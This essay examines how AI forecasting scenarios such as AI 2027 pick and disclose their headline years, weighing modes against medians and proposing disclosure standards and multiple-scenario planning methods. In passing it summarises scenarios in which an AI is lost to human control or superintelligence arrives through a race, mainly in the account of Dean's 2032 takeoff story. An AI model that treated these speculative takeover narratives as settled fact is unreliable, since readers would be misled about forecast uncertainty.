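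A forecaster's own probabilities will also change, in a way that may look dishonest. If the first forecaster had given 2028 a 12% chance, that chance would rise to 20% once 2027 ended without the event, because 12% is a fifth of the 60% that remains. Critics would accuse the forecaster of moving the goalposts by raising the chance for the next year just after the event had failed to occur, although the increase follows from the original forecast. The forecaster can prove this only if the original probabilities are on record.

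None of these ratios measures how dangerous AI is. An uneventful 2027 is weak evidence about timing and almost no evidence about whether companies would race each other or notice that their AI systems were misaligned.

### A disclosure standard

Each misreading suggests something authors should print. Inc. confused the coding milestone with the end of humanity, so readers need to know which event the year refers to. Journalists took Lifland's figures for Kokotajlo's, so the forecast needs to name its forecaster. The alternative-outcomes effect is a reason to give the chance of arrival *in* the scenario year, and the arguments that will follow in 2028 are a reason to give the chance *by the end* of it. The Independent needed an old median to compare with the new one. The table shows how AI 2027 meets or misses these requirements and two more, about prominence and updates.

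| What the authors should give | At publication, April 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| The milestone | Partly: the supplement defines the superhuman coder, the title covers only "AI" | Partly: the front page now names AGI but doesn't define it there |
| The statistic, and whose it is | Partly: Alexander's blog post calls 2027 Kokotajlo's mode, the opening text calls the story "our best guess" | Partly: the front page names the mode but calls it "our" mode |
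| The chance of arrival in the scenario year and by the end of it | No: neither is in the opening text | No: the front page only links to the latest forecasts |
| The median and 80% interval | Partly: the supplement has both for others, the blog post has only Kokotajlo's median | Partly: "somewhat longer" on the front page, figures elsewhere |
| The same prominence as the title | No | No, though the seventh paragraph is better than a footnote |
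| Updates in the same statistic | | Mostly, since January 2026 |

The last grade is the best because the January 2026 post set out modes, medians and model outputs separately, and the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* compared medians with medians and announced a tentative plan for quarterly revisions. It falls short of full marks because the milestone changed from the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder, and because the title used a mode while the headline figure in each update is a median. Authors who put a mode in a title should keep reporting the mode, next to the median, for as long as people use the title.

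These grades would be higher if publishing the information anywhere were enough. AI 2027 was unusually open by the standards of forecasting. Its authors published supplements, offered $100 for every error readers found and later graded their own predictions. Most scenario writers don't even give probabilities. But AI 2027 didn't display the information prominently enough. Authors have more reason to resist this requirement than any other, because a title is less exciting with a list of percentages under it.

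It needn't take up much room, though. The forecaster in the lognormal example, writing in January 2025 with a modal year of 2028, could print this under the title:

> The lead author's most likely year for AGI is 2028, with an 11% chance. The lead author gives a 31% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and even odds by January 2031, with an 80% interval from early 2027 to late 2041.

This disclosure takes about thirty-five words and needs only a link to the definition of AGI to be complete. It would put some readers off, and a few would ask why anyone should read a story whose date has an 11% chance of being right. The authors should be able to answer that question.

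A line like this about medians wouldn't have stopped Inc.'s writer from getting the date of humanity's end wrong, since the story itself already puts it in 2030. But it would have helped the Independent's reporter, who had already found the phrase "most likely year" and Kokotajlo's remark about longer timelines. With "2028" printed beside "2027", the reporter would have had the right year to subtract.

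## When several scenarios are better than one

A scenario can have only one date for its main event. Percentages printed under the title can show that other dates are possible, but not what the world would look like if the event happened then. Forecasters can show that by writing additional scenarios.

### Planning for more than one date

Ord's argument in *Broad Timelines* against planning only for the most likely presidential term also applies to scenarios. On Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, a plan made only for the next term would cover 35% of the probability, leaving out the 28% that falls before that term and the 37% that falls after it.

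Some of the best ways to use extra time take years to produce results. Ord lists founding a research field, building an organisation, training students and finishing a PhD, which tend to achieve less than quicker projects over three years but may achieve more over ten. In 2009 he and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, a community of people who donate part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field in which hundreds of people now work.

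Kokotajlo's numbers give a rough idea of how much to discount such projects. One that produces results only in January 2033, when the next presidential term ends, has a 37% chance of being in time, so it has to do about 2.7 times as much good as a project with immediate results to be equally worthwhile. Ord thinks differences of that size are fairly common. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, then after they allow for AI timelines it will still be their best option about half the time. He also sees a reason to favor quick work, because few people work on AI safety and governance now and each person's contribution may matter more than it will later.

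A story set in 2027 can help people prepare for an early arrival, but it doesn't help them decide which slow projects to start.

### Replacing a distribution with a few dates

Evaluating a plan for every date on which something could happen would take too long, so decision analysts often pick a few dates and give each a weight. *Swanson's rule*, which oil companies use to estimate the size of fields, takes the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, with weights of 30%, 40% and 30%. The *extended Pearson-Tukey* method takes the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, with weights of 18.5%, 63% and 18.5%.

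Swanson's rule gives a mean wait of about 8.1 years (0.3 × 2.2 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 16.7) for the lognormal forecast used earlier, which has a median wait of six years and a spread of 0.8.

| Method | Waits used | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swanson's rule | 2.2, 6.0 and 16.7 years | 8.1 years | 5.9 years |
| Extended Pearson-Tukey | 1.6, 6.0 and 22.4 years | 8.2 years | 6.9 years |
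| Whole distribution | | 8.3 years | 7.8 years |

Swanson's rule and the extended Pearson-Tukey method both get the mean almost right but understate the forecast's uncertainty. They do worse when the distribution is wider. With a spread of 1.2, the true mean is 12.3 years, while Swanson's rule gives 11.2 and extended Pearson-Tukey gives 11.9.

Extended Pearson-Tukey is more accurate, but its dates are less convenient for a writer. For a forecast made in January 2025, they are August 2026, January 2031 and May 2047. The first story would be out of date soon after publication, and the writer would have to invent 22 years of history for the last. Swanson's dates are early 2027, January 2031 and September 2041. The mode, March 2028, falls between the first two dates in both sets.

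Two dates are enough to get the mean about right. If a team sets one story at the 15th percentile and another at the 85th and weights them equally, their mean is 8.2 years. The limits of the 15-to-85 rule would therefore also be sensible dates for a pair of scenarios.

The next table shows how an official might use three stories. The scores are invented and measure how much good each policy would do in each story, out of ten.

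| Policy | Early 2027 (30%) | 2031 (40%) | 2041 (30%) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules written for today's leading AI companies | 10 | 3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| A research institute that needs five years to become useful | 0 | 7 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Emergency powers to pause any dangerous AI project | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.3 |

The emergency powers have the highest weighted score, although they aren't the best policy in any of the three stories. An official who had read only one of the stories would have chosen a different policy.

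Writers would have to make clear that each story's weight covers a range of dates. The 30% on the first story covers all the early arrivals, roughly those before December 2028. This forecaster's chance of AGI in 2027 itself is only 11%. The middle story covers the 40% between December 2028 and February 2034, and the last covers everything later. Printing these ranges with the stories would be much safer than printing "30%" next to "2027".

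The method also gives inaccurate probabilities for deadlines. This forecaster gives a 59% chance that AGI takes more than five years and a 42% chance that it takes more than seven. Swanson's three points change those chances to 70% and 30%, because they put all the middle weight at six years. Someone deciding whether to start a five-year project should use the full distribution, as Ord did for his book.

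If the forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance of never arriving, the 90th percentile is no longer a date, and one of the stories has to describe a world without AGI. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, includes such a story among its five scenarios. In "Plateau", AI companies run short of useful training data by 2026 and AI settles into narrow but useful jobs, with small, cheap models running locally. Progress in 2026 has been much faster than that, so the story's early dates already look wrong, but a later plateau is still possible and a set of scenarios should probably include one.

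### Why moving the dates isn't enough

Scenarios set in three different years need three different stories. Reusing one story would be much less work, but the world would have changed too much by the later dates for it to fit. Ord expects an arrival in 2028 to look something like AI 2027, with a company recklessly starting a cycle of AI systems improving themselves. By 2035, besides the changes in companies, chips and public opinion described earlier, China may have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's largest source of chips. AI systems may also work quite differently, since large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote his essay. People who warned about AI in the 2020s may have lost their influence because nothing dramatic had happened.

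Romeo Dean, who made AI 2027's forecasts of computing power and security, wrote a later story, *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2032. By then AI is the top political issue in the United States, unemployment is 7% to 8%, and robots do several basic service jobs. China has learned to mass-produce the machines that print the most advanced chips, so it depends much less on foreign suppliers than it does in a story set in 2027.

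The story then splits into a fast takeoff and a slow one. In the fast version, AI systems invent algorithms that need far less data and reach superintelligence within months. The United States wins the race but eventually loses control of its AI. In the slow version, AI systems improve by learning on the job, which favors the country that can put the most of them to work. China overtakes the United States, partly by building more robots, and by June 2035 it has a superintelligence that follows its wishes.

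The endings differ because Dean expects the speed of takeoff to affect both who wins and whether humans stay in control. In a fast takeoff, the United States still has its present lead in computing power, and nobody has much time to make the AI safe. A slow takeoff gives China time to catch up and lets researchers solve more of the safety problems. Dean doesn't think China is inherently more likely to keep control of its AI. Lifland expects takeoff to be slower if the AI arrives later, so a writer who moves a story from 2027 to 2035 may also have to change the ending.

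A story set later also gives readers different things to argue about. One commenter thought *A 2032 Takeoff Story* made it too easy for China to turn its industrial lead into victory. The commenter argued that the United States could use its much weaker but still superhuman AI to develop cheap, highly destructive weapons and threaten to retaliate with them. Dean changed his mind about the Chinese chip industry after talking to experts. His date for its progress was his median when he wrote that part, but soon became closer to his 30th percentile. The story's dates for the superhuman coder and for Chinese chips may therefore be at quite different percentiles of his forecasts.

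### What the later dates mean

A commenter in one online discussion reported that Kokotajlo had begun work on a branch of AI 2027 with the events moved back to 2032. The AI Futures Project's blog posts from the end of December 2025 to early October 2026 include neither that branch nor a set of stories spread across the project's forecasts. Dean's story comes closest, but it is a single author's work, written over three Sundays. He posted it partly to encourage other people to publish quick scenarios.

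The year 2032 in Dean's story is a forecast, but it's not clear whether it's a mode or a median. He calls the story his "mainline" scenario and "very central" to how he expects AI to develop, which could describe either.

The team had been similarly relaxed about the choice of year from the start. When work on AI 2027 began, Kokotajlo and Lifland held a workshop at which each participant had two hours to write a "Median/modal" scenario. Under the instructions, which Dean reprinted, participants were to start from their median for superintelligence, "or mode, if you prefer", and imagine the world if it arrived in exactly that year. They could miss the year if the story led elsewhere. The standard for the events was stricter, since participants were supposed to write a story so likely that they couldn't think of a likelier one with the same amount of detail.

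The organisers thus let each writer choose between the mode and the median. This was harmless in a workshop, because people with different forecasts would write stories with different dates anyway. The choice matters more when a team publishes only one story.

The year in the title of *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, is a recommendation. In the story, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, which is what the authors think should happen. Without that agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, so 2030 is a forecast conditional on governments not stepping in. The project's announcement doesn't call 2030 a mode or a median, and it can't have been everyone's median, because Lifland had earlier told AXRP that his own median for superintelligence was probably 2036.

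| Scenario | Date | Event | What the date is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 2027 | Takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence | A forecast, the lead author's mode |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | 2032 | Superhuman coder | A forecast by one author, with no statistic given |
| AI 2040: Plan A | 2030 | Superintelligence if governments don't act | A conditional forecast, with no statistic given |
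| AI 2040: Plan A | 2040 | Superintelligence after an agreed delay | A recommendation |

The project's announcement calls Plan A, the scenario in the last row, "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Rodriguez and Cox (2026) repeated the point when they introduced an interview with Kokotajlo. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) also says that Plan A "isn't another prediction". The word "another" suggests that Alexander thinks of AI 2027 as a prediction, although on the day it came out he encouraged readers to see it as a fast scenario.

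AI 2027 and AI 2040 therefore differ mainly in what governments do, and don't show an early and a late arrival from the same forecast. On AXRP, Filan suggested to Lifland, who agreed, that the good ending of AI 2027 mostly combined a forecast of what governments would do with hopeful assumptions about alignment, while the new scenario would combine hopeful assumptions about governments with a forecast of how alignment research would progress.

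Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for TED-AI had a 10th percentile in 2027, a median in 2030 and a 90th percentile after 2050. The project has now written about the first two of these years, more or less by accident, because superintelligence in Plan A would have come in 2030 without the delay. It has written nothing set near the 90th percentile, since even Dean's story, set in 2032, is much closer to the median.

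### What extra scenarios cost

The most obvious drawback of writing several scenarios is the time it takes. AI 2027 took more than a year to write, and the AI Futures Project spent most of another year on Plan A, which has six named authors. A team that began three scenarios of that quality in early 2024 might have finished in 2027, too late for the first story to be useful as a warning.

Stories that give different dates for the main event can share their early chapters, which saves some work, but they must split before that event. AI 2027 and *A 2032 Takeoff Story* each have two endings that split after AI has automated coding, so that milestone has the same date in both versions of each story. To show uncertainty about the date, AI 2027 would have needed a branch in 2026 or early 2027 in which progress slowed down.

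A team could leave the alternative scenarios to other people, but writing them in-house seems a more reliable way to get a full set. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative, but Lifland told AXRP that the entries were less exciting than the team had hoped, and that few good works of any kind had built on AI 2027. The Centre for Future Generations wrote all five of its scenarios itself. It first worked out systematically how the stories should differ, then revised them after structured feedback from outside experts.

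Readers' attention is harder to divide among several scenarios than the work of producing them. AI 2027's website had about a million early visitors, and according to 80,000 Hours, video adaptations have had millions of views. Nobody knows whether three scenarios would have attracted as many people, or whether most visitors would have read more than one.

Publishing several scenarios with different dates may not convey the range, because people who summarize them may mention only one. When 80,000 Hours introduced Kokotajlo to its listeners, it described AI 2027 as a path to AGI by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030, without mentioning the ending in which humans stay in control. The interviewer was friendly and knew the work well. If a short summary can omit one of two endings, it can probably omit two of three dates. Readers may also treat a pair of stories as opposing sides. One participant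 in a discussion of AI 2027 thought a third ending, about a quite different concern, would have encouraged people to imagine how events might unfold instead of arguing for one of the two.

If readers will remember only one of three dates, setting the scenarios at Swanson's points at least makes the middle date a good one to remember. People tend to assume the middle scenario is the central one, as Goodhart warned, and here it would be the median.

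For most teams, the best compromise is probably one detailed story and two short ones, published on the same page. Dean wrote his in three days, while AI 2027 took more than a year. He admits that his isn't very well researched and its endings are weak, but even a rough story set in 2031 or 2041 would show readers which of their plans depend on an early arrival. The long story would still get most of the attention and probably the title, so the team would have to choose its date as carefully as if it were the only one.
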